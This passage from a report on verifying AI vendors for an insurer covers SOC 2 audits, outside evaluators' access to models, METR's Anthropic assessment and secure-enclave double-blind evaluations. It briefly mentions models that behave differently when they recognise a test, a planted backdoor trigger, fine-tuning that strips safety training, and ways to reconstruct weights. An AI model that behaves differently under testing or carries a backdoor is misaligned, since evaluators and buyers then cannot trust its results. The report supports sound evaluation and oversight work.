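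Repeating the measurement would be harder in security than at a chimney, where a technician can insert a probe and compare two numbers. Some SOC 2 tests are nearly as simple, such as checking whether 25 former employees still have access, and a second auditor could repeat that check with a new sample from the same records. But two honest auditors might disagree about whether a supplier's plan for handling stolen weights is adequate, because that is a matter of judgement.

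The larger obstacle is the lack of a central authority. Gujarat had a regulator that required the audits, received the reports and could punish plants. SOC 2 audits are voluntary, and each buyer requests the report separately. A central pool would need an organisation that many suppliers can't easily ignore, such as a large cloud marketplace or a group of insurers that buy from the same AI companies. Suppliers would also object to letting a randomly chosen, unfamiliar auditor look through their systems, which is a reasonable concern for a company guarding model weights. The pool could include only auditors that the suppliers had already vetted.

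The researchers changed several things together, so their main result can't show which change had the largest effect. If repeat checks alone produced much of it, the reform would be fairly easy to adopt, because suppliers could keep choosing their auditors. If the effect came mainly from changing how auditors are paid, repeat checks alone would help less than hoped. Even the full system would not stop attacks from outside the audit's scope.

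### How the accounting profession responded

*AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026) describes guidance that the AICPA sent in May 2026 to its peer reviewers, the outside accountants who check audit firms' work. Reviewers should ask about a firm's use of SOC 2 software, its ties to vendors, and whether its audits took a reasonable amount of time. If the answers are worrying, a reviewer may select several SOC 2 audits, often about five, from different partners at the firm and compare them with one another and with audits from earlier years.

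Comparing reports is a sensible change because a reviewer who reads only one copied report can't tell that it is a copy. If half of a firm's reports came from one template and the reviewer chose five at random, the chance of getting at least two copies would be about 81%. If only a fifth were copies, it would be about 26%. So the method should work well against firms that copy nearly everything, but much less well against a firm that copies reports for only a few clients.

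When a reviewer finds identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests across a firm's audits, the reviewer will probably conclude that the audits don't conform to professional standards. The firm may then have to revise its quality system or have an outsider review completed audits. A buyer who relied on one of those reports might not learn of the problem from either step.

The AICPA's staff also planned, from 1 June 2026, to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. In a separate programme, which has existed since the mid-2010s and continues for these firms, an expert re-examines a reviewer's conclusions. This resembles the repeat measurements in Gujarat, except that the expert checks the auditor's reviewer instead of the auditor. The payment problem also affects peer review, because an audit firm normally hires and pays its own reviewer.

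A draft annual report in the New York committee's papers gives the results of 214 peer reviews in 2025 of firms that perform audits or similar work. Twenty-six firms (12%) failed and another 20 (9%) passed with deficiencies. The reviews covered all of the firms' work, not just SOC 2, so the results don't show how good SOC 2 audits are. But enough firms fell short that it's worth asking for an auditor's latest peer review result.

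A large insurer can also make the reviewers' comparison itself. It probably holds SOC 2 reports from dozens of software suppliers, and some of those suppliers will have the same auditor. Somebody could spend an afternoon comparing the parts of that auditor's reports that ought to differ, such as the exceptions, the sample sizes and the reasons the auditor couldn't test a control.

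## What can an evaluator learn through controlled access to a model?

Even a well-run SOC 2 audit gives the insurer little information about the model itself, so somebody has to test the model. The insurer can do this through the ordinary interface, like any customer. An outside evaluator could learn more if the supplier let it run agreed tests on the model without receiving a copy. This is controlled access, also known in the literature as "structured access".

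Controlled access began as a way to prevent misuse. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) observed that a model is both information and a tool. Its weights are a file that people can copy, and with the right computer, people can use them to write essays or sort documents. A developer can let others use the model without giving them the file. The developer then has to control who uses the model and for what, and stop users from modifying or rebuilding it to escape those rules.

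Shevlane argued that publishing a model with part of it withheld works badly. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The model was unusable until a user found substitute code online, which then gave them full use of it. A developer also can't take back a file it has released, but it can close a user's account.

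Shevlane suggested only briefly that outside researchers could examine a private model's inner workings at arm's length. Bucknall and Trager (2023) focused on such researchers in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, asking how little access would be enough for useful research. The answer depends on what the evaluator wants to find out. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, matched types of test to the access each one needs. They use "audit" to mean an outside evaluation of an AI system.

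### Queries alone

With query access, also called black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads the answers. The evaluator can run a benchmark, repeat the insurer's test on 500 old claims or try to prompt the model into misbehaving. This access reveals little beyond the answers, though a rival who collected enough of them could use them for distillation.

A supplier may filter what goes into the model and what comes out, so the evaluator sees only the combined result of the model and its filters. Casper and colleagues warn that a supplier that knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

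Querying a model can reveal a fault but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every input. Suppose an intruder has altered the weights so that the model approves any claim containing one particular six-character garage code. With 36 possible characters in each position, there are about 2.2 billion codes. An evaluator who tried a million of them would have roughly a 1 in 2,200 chance of finding the right one, and would probably report that the model was handling claims correctly.

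The evaluator also cannot find out why the model approved a claim just by asking it. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions tended not to match how the models had reached them. The insurer's log of decisions and rationales has the same weakness.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends queries, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that they are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and test the actual system rather than a description of it. It overstates the case by calling the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, since some models behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. But queries are the right method if the insurer wants to know how often the model agrees with its staff on motor claims, because that depends on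 the model's answers. The argument for deeper access is strongest for rare failures and deliberately planted ones.

### Probabilities and further training

A language model picks each word, or fragment of a word, from a list of candidates, each with a probability. A customer may see only the word it picked. An evaluator who also sees the probabilities can distinguish a model that assigns a 51% probability to paying a claim from one that assigns 99%. Without them, the evaluator would have to repeat the question about 9,600 times to measure that 51% to within a percentage point. Seeing the probabilities helps less when a model reasons at length before answering, because the answer's probability then applies only to that one chain of reasoning.

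Probabilities also help an evaluator search for failures, since they show whether a change of wording brought the model closer to a bad answer. The extra information in each answer also helps someone trying to copy the model.

Some suppliers let outsiders fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples the outsiders choose. OpenAI offered this for GPT-3.5 without releasing the weights. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the supplier has trained the model not to show. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. A model that refuses to forge a medical report may still be able to forge one. An insurer that plans to fine-tune a model on its own claims records should want someone to run this test, because its training could accidentally weaken a safeguard.

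The evaluator doesn't get a copy of the weights, but the supplier can see the evaluator's training examples. The evaluator still can't see the supplier's training data or be sure that the version it fine-tuned is the one on sale.

### Inside the model

White-box access lets an evaluator inspect a model's weights and its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input. The evaluator can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. It can use these to search for inputs that cause failures instead of guessing, so it is more likely, though not certain, to find something like the garage code.

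Activations can provide some evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues use the example of a model that panders to its users' politics, but an insurer might worry more about a model that bases its recommendations on claimants' nationality. The evaluator could train a small program to guess each claimant's nationality from the model's activations. If no such program does better than chance, the model probably isn't using nationality. An evaluator that could only query the model could say only that it had found no examples. A program that guessed well would be weaker evidence that the model does use nationality, because the model may hold information that it never uses. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are still imperfect.

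The risk of a leak is greater too, even if the evaluator never receives the file of weights. Much of a language model consists of layers that multiply a list of *n* numbers, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*, to give

*y* = *Wx*

An evaluator who records *x* and *y* for *n* sufficiently different inputs can line them up as the columns of two tables, *X* and *Y*, and in principle recover the layer's weights:

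*W* = *YX*⁻¹

If *n* is 10,000, one long document might be enough, because the model repeats the multiplication for every word fragment. Casper and colleagues warn of this kind of reconstruction, but say that sharing a small subset of the weights would probably do no harm. A rule against sharing weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to protect the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the two sides take disputed requests to someone who can decide.

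Another solution is to have the evaluator work on the supplier's machines in a secure room at the supplier's premises. Other industries inspect sites in person despite the cost. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. The evaluator would see whatever was on the machines in the room, but the supplier could keep another version of the model, or the training data, somewhere else.

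### Documents and staff

An evaluator can also read the supplier's internal records and question its employees, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access. This doesn't include the other kinds of access, since an evaluator can have all the documents and still be unable to run tests. But it is the only kind that provides evidence about the insurer's fifth claim, which concerns what the training data was. It also makes the other tests more efficient. If the supplier's staff have noticed that the model misreads handwritten garage estimates, the evaluator can test that first.

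The evaluator keeps whatever confidential details they remember, and the supplier can't revoke that knowledge as it could revoke an account. But the supplier can choose which records to show, and the evaluator may not know what to ask for.

### What suppliers object to

Suppliers have been reluctant to give outsiders access because of user privacy, system security and intellectual property, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with PETs* by OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union on the AI Act in 2021, asserting that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and a fault like the garage code counts against it.

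The security objection is stronger, because an evaluator that works with several suppliers is an attractive target. METR, a Californian non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, has disclosed two attacks (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key to publicly available models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, other attackers probed METR's systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information. It had already described its precautions in February (METR, 2026). It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss by codename.

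Casper and colleagues reply that contracts, training and professional penalties could reduce the risk to roughly the level posed by a supplier's own employees. Employees may even be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This argument seems right for trade secrets that people carry in their heads. But Casper and colleagues concede that, without outside legal backing, a supplier may be less able to enforce its rules on visiting evaluators than on its staff. The think tank RUSI (2026) has since brought together suppliers, evaluators and security specialists to work on the risks of giving access to closed models.

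Cost is a harder objection to answer. METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, that roughly half a person-year of METR's staff time would cost about $160,000, not counting the time of the Anthropic staff it interviewed. By comparison, Delve offered one customer a SOC 2 audit for between $6,000 and $15,000. A large supplier could easily pay for a METR-style assessment, but the small company that sells the insurer a claims tool probably couldn't.

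### Sending the test to the model

Remote tools could lower both the cost and the risk. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* argues that many AI systems go without outside checks, while the few people who do check them often get too much access. Casper and colleagues argue that evaluators get too little access, but the two positions are compatible because an evaluator may need to run more kinds of test without needing to see more of the supplier's secrets. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access, which lets the evaluator run any process on the model but not copy its weights.

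OpenMined's software for this is PySyft. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the basic exchange, in which a researcher proposes questions remotely, the model's owner approves them and the researcher receives the answers and nothing else about the owner's systems. With the mock models that Casper and colleagues describe, an evaluation for the insurer might go like this:

1. The supplier provides a mock model and mock data, in the same format as the real ones but with nothing secret in them.
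2. The evaluator writes its test and runs it on the mock versions until it works.
3. It submits the code and states what it wants back, for example the percentage of 500 old claims on which the model agrees with the insurer's staff.
4. An employee of the supplier reads the code and approves or rejects it.
5. The supplier runs the code on the real model and returns the percentage.

The employee in step 4 has to judge how much the output could reveal. A percentage calculated from 500 claims has only 501 possible values, so it carries about nine bits of information. The model's activations for every claim would carry billions of bits. The software can also apply differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to an answer to obscure any one person's record.

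People have used the system on a small scale. The UK government's case study *OpenMined* reports that a project ending in November 2023 installed it at Dailymotion and LinkedIn and gave four outside researchers access to the platforms' recommendation systems. EleutherAI, a research group, later worked with OpenMined to run its own safety tests on a non-public language model. Neither case shows that a leading supplier would approve demanding tests of its best model.

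The method also leaves two problems unsolved. The supplier reads the test before running it, which is a problem if the questions must stay secret. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) rightly want remote evaluations to protect the evaluator as well as the model's owner. The evaluator must also trust the supplier to run the approved code on the real model and return the true result. Secure enclaves are meant to help with both problems.

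### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most extensive recent example of controlled access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is a good test of how much an outsider can learn and how much of that others can read, although an insurer wouldn't ask the same question.

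From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic gave METR unpublished information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes training metrics, computing power, unreleased models' benchmark scores and interviews with staff. METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

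Access to records let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement wasn't false, but outsiders couldn't have known how close the estimate was to two. An insurer has the same difficulty when reading a supplier's sales material.

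METR also partly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices of method gave 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny reports. Because that range is so wide, a reader would want to see METR's other evidence for the estimate, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move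 faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered.

Anthropic has withheld the unredacted report from a parliamentary committee as well as from the public. The chair of the House of Commons business committee wrote to the company in November about the redactions. In reply, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to provide the unredacted report and wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work." The commercial reason may be genuine, but an insurer should assume that it would be refused too.

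Redactions don't always matter this much. OpenAI also had parts of METR's evaluation of GPT-5 redacted, but Sato, of METR, said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions or tone. A buyer can't tell how much redactions matter from the number of blacked-out lines, so it helps that METR is allowed to say whether its findings depend on the redacted material.

Anthropic widened the arrangement while METR was still working on the assessment. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which Anthropic published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company can't veto the six evaluators' conclusions, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) stressed that Anthropic can still require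 some redactions. Both are right, and the November assessment shows that METR reaches its own conclusions from evidence that Anthropic controls.

### Government institutes and graded assurance

Government bodies may see things that no buyer will. White's letter mentions Anthropic's work with Britain's AI Security Institute on the safety and security of its models, and METR also works with the institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot in which the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, provided biology questions and Anthropic provided an open model as a stand-in for its own.

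This work should make models safer for everyone, including the insurer, but it is less useful as evidence for a purchase. An institute that studies whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon won't test it on garage estimates, and it has good reasons to keep dangerous findings private.

An institute, a commercial evaluator and METR can base their opinions on very different access, and a buyer has no easy way to compare those opinions. The European Union's code of practice expects "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what that means. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and others, proposes a common scale of four AI Assurance Levels, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checking that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor.

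An insurer could use a scale like this to judge roughly how thorough an evaluation was, much as it can use "Type II" on a SOC 2 report. The scale would also address one of Casper and colleagues' main conclusions, that nobody can properly interpret an evaluation without knowing what access the evaluator had. But buyers may remember that an evaluation had a level without remembering which one. A hurried reader could already mistake OpenAI's Level 1 self-assessment in the STAR registry for something stronger.

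### The opinion that reaches the buyer

However much access the evaluator has, the insurer receives only the evaluator's opinion. The insurer can't rerun the tests and may not be able to read the evidence, so it has to judge the evaluator.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of the models. By Anthropic's standard, an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates. METR's record is more reassuring than either fact. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the report's use of a staff survey. Anthropic gave METR more access three months later, despite this public criticism.

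Still, METR can do this work only if suppliers keep giving it access. A reader commenting on METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot covering several companies, pointed out a footnote in which METR acknowledges that a company could have withdrawn at any time without the public knowing. Suppose ten suppliers agree to an evaluation, four would get a bad report, and three of those four withdraw. The public then sees seven reports, six of them favourable, and concludes that 86% of suppliers are sound when the true figure is 60%. An insurer can reduce this risk slightly by asking a supplier whether it has ever started an outside evaluation whose results were never published.

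The same pilot was also less useful for choosing between suppliers, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The insurer would have to compare them itself, using opinions that may be based on different access and different redactions.

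## How does an evaluation inside a secure enclave work?

An evaluator that tests a model remotely has to trust the supplier with its questions and its results, because the supplier controls the machine. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the chip seals off so that even the machine's operator can't read the memory inside. The supplier and the evaluator can each send their secrets into the enclave, and the chip signs a statement identifying the software that received them.

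Chip makers designed enclaves for companies that rent machines from a cloud provider. A dishonest provider could look at a customer's data, or run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). An evaluator has the same two worries about a supplier.

### Keys, start-up and the signed report

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, a signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

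The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a separate key, which it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data.

Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the evaluator's questions to the supplier. The evaluator needs to know which software is running, and a measured start-up provides this information. Software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the test, and each layer computes a hash of the next one before handing over control. A supplier that altered the test program would change its hash. To hide the change, it would have to alter the layer that computes the hash, but that would change the hash recorded by the layer below. The chip signs all the hashes, and this signed report is the hardware attestation.

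The chip's signed report describes the software as it was when it loaded. Trask and colleagues point out that an administrator who could log in after the signing could change the program, so the enclave's operating system must have remote logins, keyboard and screen disabled.

A hash also identifies a program without showing what it does. Trask and colleagues propose a reproducible build, in which the developers publish the source code and anyone who compiles it gets exactly the same file, and therefore the same hash. The evaluator can read the code, compile it and compare the hashes. An insurer without the staff for this could rely on somebody else's check, because one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

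With a report it can check, the supplier can send its weights into the enclave as follows:

1. The enclave creates a fresh pair of keys, a public key *pk* and a private key *sk* that never leaves it.
2. The chip signs a report that contains *pk* and the software hashes.
3. The supplier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expects. It also checks that the report includes a random number it has just sent, which rules out an old report.
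4. The supplier uses *pk* to generate a new key *k* and a locked copy of it, *c*. It encrypts the weights with *k* and sends them along with *c*.
5. The enclave unlocks *c* with *sk*, which gives it *k*, and decrypts the weights.

In cryptographers' notation, steps 4 and 5 are

(*k*, *c*) = Encapsulate(*pk*) and *k* = Decapsulate(*sk*, *c*)

The signed report must contain the public key. Otherwise the machine's operator could show the supplier a genuine report, substitute its own public key and read the weights. The evaluator sends its questions in the same way, under a different key.

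### The three steps of Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues built these tools into a complete scheme that also covers the buyer. Before an evaluation starts, the evaluator and a regulator agree on the test code and the questions, which the supplier never sees.

Some enclaves are too small for the full model, so there is an optional first step to compress it. The supplier uploads the full model to an enclave, which rounds the weights to fewer digits, encrypts the compressed model and returns it to the supplier. The enclave also publishes a signed statement that gives the hashes of both models and confirms that one is a compressed version of the other.

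The confidential test runs in a new enclave. The supplier uploads the compressed model, and the evaluator uploads the test code and questions. The enclave runs the model and test code in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the enclave's own software. The test produces one overall score, which the enclave publishes with the hashes of the model and the test before shutting down.

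In the last step, the insurer uses the model. A third enclave fetches the earlier statements from the public log and includes them in its own signed report, so the insurer can read the score before sending a claim. The supplier uploads the model again, and the enclave stops if the hash doesn't match. The insurer then sends an encrypted claim and gets back an encrypted answer with a signed receipt that links the model, claim, answer and score.

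| Step | Who uploads what | Who receives the output | What goes into the public log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the model | Supplier: full weights | Supplier: compressed weights | Hashes of both versions |
| Run the test | Supplier: compressed weights. Evaluator: test code and questions | Everyone: the score | The score, with hashes of the model and the test |
| Serve the model | Supplier: weights. Insurer: a claim | Insurer: the answer and a receipt | No claims or answers |

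All uploads are encrypted. At each step, the enclave publishes its start-up report, which both the supplier and the evaluator can check before sending anything.

The insurer can check that a genuine chip signed the score, that the enclave ran the published software, and that the model's hash matches the one on its receipts. It can't check that the questions were sensible, because it has only their hash. The regulator has seen the questions and can confirm that the hash belongs to the test it agreed to. The insurer still relies on the regulator's opinion of the test, but it doesn't have to take anyone's word that the test took place.

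Schnabl and colleagues write that the signed statement binds the score to the hashes of the model and the test, but in their pseudocode the chip signs only the two hashes. This would let someone attach a false score to a genuine signature, so the design needs correcting before anyone builds it.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues tested the scheme on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. AI models normally run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: multiple-choice questions, news articles to summarise, and messages meant to provoke toxic answers.

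| | Enclave on a processor | Ordinary processor | GPU without an enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

A token is a word or part of a word. The enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU ($5.80 / $0.12). Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that figure compares the ordinary processor with the GPU ($2.61 / $0.12).

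Most of that comes from not using a GPU. The enclave slowed the processor by only about 10%, but using it cost 2.2 times as much because the team had to rent a machine twice the size and leave half its cores for the host. Running on all eight cores of the larger machine without an enclave cost $3.01.

The enclave doesn't seem to have made the model less accurate either. The same compressed model scored 52.6% on the smaller machine and 48.6% on the larger one, and Schnabl and colleagues attribute such differences to randomness in how the model picks its words. Much of the gap between these scores and the GPU's 58.9% came from answers the marking program couldn't read. Excluding those answers, roughly a tenth of the total, the model in the enclave scored 57.4%.

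For an evaluation, speed is a bigger problem than price. If the model wrote 1,000 tokens about each of the insurer's 500 old claims, the test would cost about $29 in the enclave and 60 cents on the GPU, a negligible difference for the insurer. But it would take about 75 hours in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU. The delay would be worse in everyday use. At 100,000 claims a year, one enclave would need nearly 21 months to process each year's claims.

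### Confidential GPUs

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a GPU version could reduce the overhead to about five times. The overhead measured on newer hardware is much lower.

NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU with a confidential computing mode, which extends the sealed area from the processor to the GPU and encrypts the link between them. Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this mode didn't work across several GPUs, which ruled out large models. The mode now works across several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports running models of up to 397 billion weights on eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs, with the links between the GPUs also encrypted.

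Published overheads differ a lot, even on similar hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100s, and the loss shrank as the GPU handled more work at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the H200. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found larger losses on a single H100, about 15% and 17.5% of normal speed for the two models tested. The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the confidential speed instead of the normal speed.

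Asad and Grunseid's explanation for such differences is that the GPU calculates about as fast as before and the delay comes from communication. Each instruction that the processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. In one of their tests, the software sent about 185 instructions for every step in which the model produced text, so each step took about

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 ms

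longer. Software that bundles the instructions together avoids most of this. With good settings, Asad and Grunseid lost about 1–3% of throughput, but with standard software they lost 30–40%. They work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures, though they were open about the bad ones. They tested one machine, took its security for granted and didn't time the start-up checks.

An evaluation may be one of the less favourable uses of an enclave. On eight GPUs, Asad and Grunseid lost about 14% when the model's answers were 256 tokens long and about 3% when they were 2,048 tokens long. The loss would probably be at the high end for a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers, or for a motor claim with a long file and a short recommendation.

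Even so, cost is no longer a good reason to refuse this kind of test. If a confidential GPU rents for the same price as an ordinary one, the prototype's cost per 100,000 tokens would rise from $0.12 to $0.14 with a 15% loss of speed, or to $0.20 with a 40% loss.

### From GPT-2 to Gemini

In 2024, OpenMined ran a tiny pilot with Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute. It tested GPT-2, an old model, in place of Anthropic's own, using five rows of a public biology dataset. Anthropic could read the institute's test code but not the questions, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*.

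The timing is the most informative result. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes. The computers ran for 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants also asked for a simpler display, like the padlock in a web browser, because the system had shown them a lot of technical detail.

Google DeepMind announced a more serious trial on 27 August 2026, in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to a student seeing the exam paper in advance. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a model it had never released for download. AVERI, a research institute that works on verifying AI, brought unreleased questions that no model had processed. They came from the industry group MLCommons and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm.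 Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content in a local context.

The tests ran on one H100 in Google's cloud, and OpenMined's PySyft software handled the uploads and approvals. In the general procedure, one side launches and pays for the enclave, but its only special power is to switch the enclave off. Both sides check the signed report, upload their files and read each other's code. Nothing runs until both approve, and they decide beforehand who receives the result.

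Reading each other's code is a problem when the code is a trade secret. Even a secret program is built from ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, and the secret lies in how the supplier combines them. Trask and colleagues therefore propose letting the supplier black out parts of its code if the software guarantees that the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator can then approve the code without reading all of it.

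In the pilot with Google's Gemini, some of the code stayed closed to inspection and outside the agreed list, because rewriting the model's software to use only open components was too much work. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Trask and colleagues also admit that outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds of Google's enclave operating system, and that Google's own services signed and verified the hardware attestation.

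Those admissions matter because Google held several roles in the test. Trask and colleagues say that an enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't collude. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the company that wasn't supposed to see the questions. It had also written the uninspected code and ran the service that verified the enclave. Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." It would be safer to say that Google would have had to subvert its own systems to see them, which is still far better protection than sending the questions through the ordinary interface.

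OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the central milestone as two organisations using enclaves to protect their actual secrets, and the pilot reached it. The pilot was much less useful to a buyer, because Trask and colleagues publish no scores, and their procedure has no public log and no step that connects the tested model to the one customers use. Schnabl and colleagues designed the log and the connecting step but tried them only on a small open model. An insurer would need an evaluation that protects real secrets and also includes the log and the connecting step, and nobody seems to have done this yet for a commercial model.

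Model size is another limit. Trask and colleagues say that leading models are growing beyond trillions of weights. A trillion weights at 4 bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which would require at least seven H100s, but the pilot used only one. Asad and Grunseid's tests suggest that eight GPUs in one machine would work, but the tests didn't cover models spread over several machines.

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were still the main bottleneck, so a standard contract and a standard list of permitted operations would probably save more time than a faster chip. Government interest may help with this. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both developers and data owners, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards. ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving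 Methods for AI Evaluations* names NIST's AI centre, CAISI, as the partner.

### What the insurer still has to trust

The chip maker is the hardest party to avoid trusting. Everything else depends on its signature, and outsiders can't rebuild the chip's lowest layers of software because they are closed. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so an operator can't use them to target a particular evaluator. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both made the enclave hardware and owned the cloud. A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but would take much more computation.

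Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several makers, so that a reader can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false score harder to pass off, but it also makes a leak more likely. Suppose each of three makers has an independent 5% chance that somebody has secretly broken its enclaves. The chance that all three are broken, so that every signature could be false, is about 1 in 8,000. The chance that at least one is broken, which is enough to leak the weights or the test questions, is about 1 in 7. A supplier would therefore have good reason to refuse, even if its buyers liked the idea.

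Somebody also has to read all of the published code, because a fault in any layer, including the operating system, could expose the secrets or let someone change the result. Publishing the code makes this check possible, but it doesn't mean that anyone competent has done it, so the insurer should ask who has.

The sandbox matters most to the supplier, because the evaluator's code runs right next to the weights. A working sandbox releases only the score, which reveals far too little for anyone to steal the model that way, but if the sandbox fails, the test code might be able to copy the weights. The sandbox also doesn't stop leaks from serving the model. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that a customer might still extract information about the model through its answers.

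The scheme's biggest weakness for an insurer is that it lets a supplier test the compressed model and serve the large one. The signed statement from the first step shows that the enclave made the compressed model from the large one by a published method, but it doesn't show that the two behave alike.

Schnabl and colleagues compared different levels of compression. Counting only readable answers, the model got 56.2% of the multiple-choice questions right at 4 bits per weight and 57.5% at 8 bits. It gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 at 4 bits and 11 at 8 bits. The averages are reassuringly close, but 12 in 500 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from roughly 1% to 4%, so one version could be twice as toxic as the other without this test detecting the difference. Two versions with the same score could also give different answers about which claims to pay. Now that enclaves can hold much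 larger models, the insurer should ask for a test of the same weights that will handle its claims.

### Broken enclaves

Researchers have repeatedly broken enclave protections. Schnabl and colleagues already cited attacks published in 2021, 2024 and 2025, and 2026 has brought more.

In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues showed in *DDRop* that someone with physical access to a server could interfere with enclaves on both Intel and AMD processors, and could also forge the hardware attestation on Intel's. The attacker needs control of the server as well, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The equipment is small and cheap, so the main obstacle is getting to the machine.

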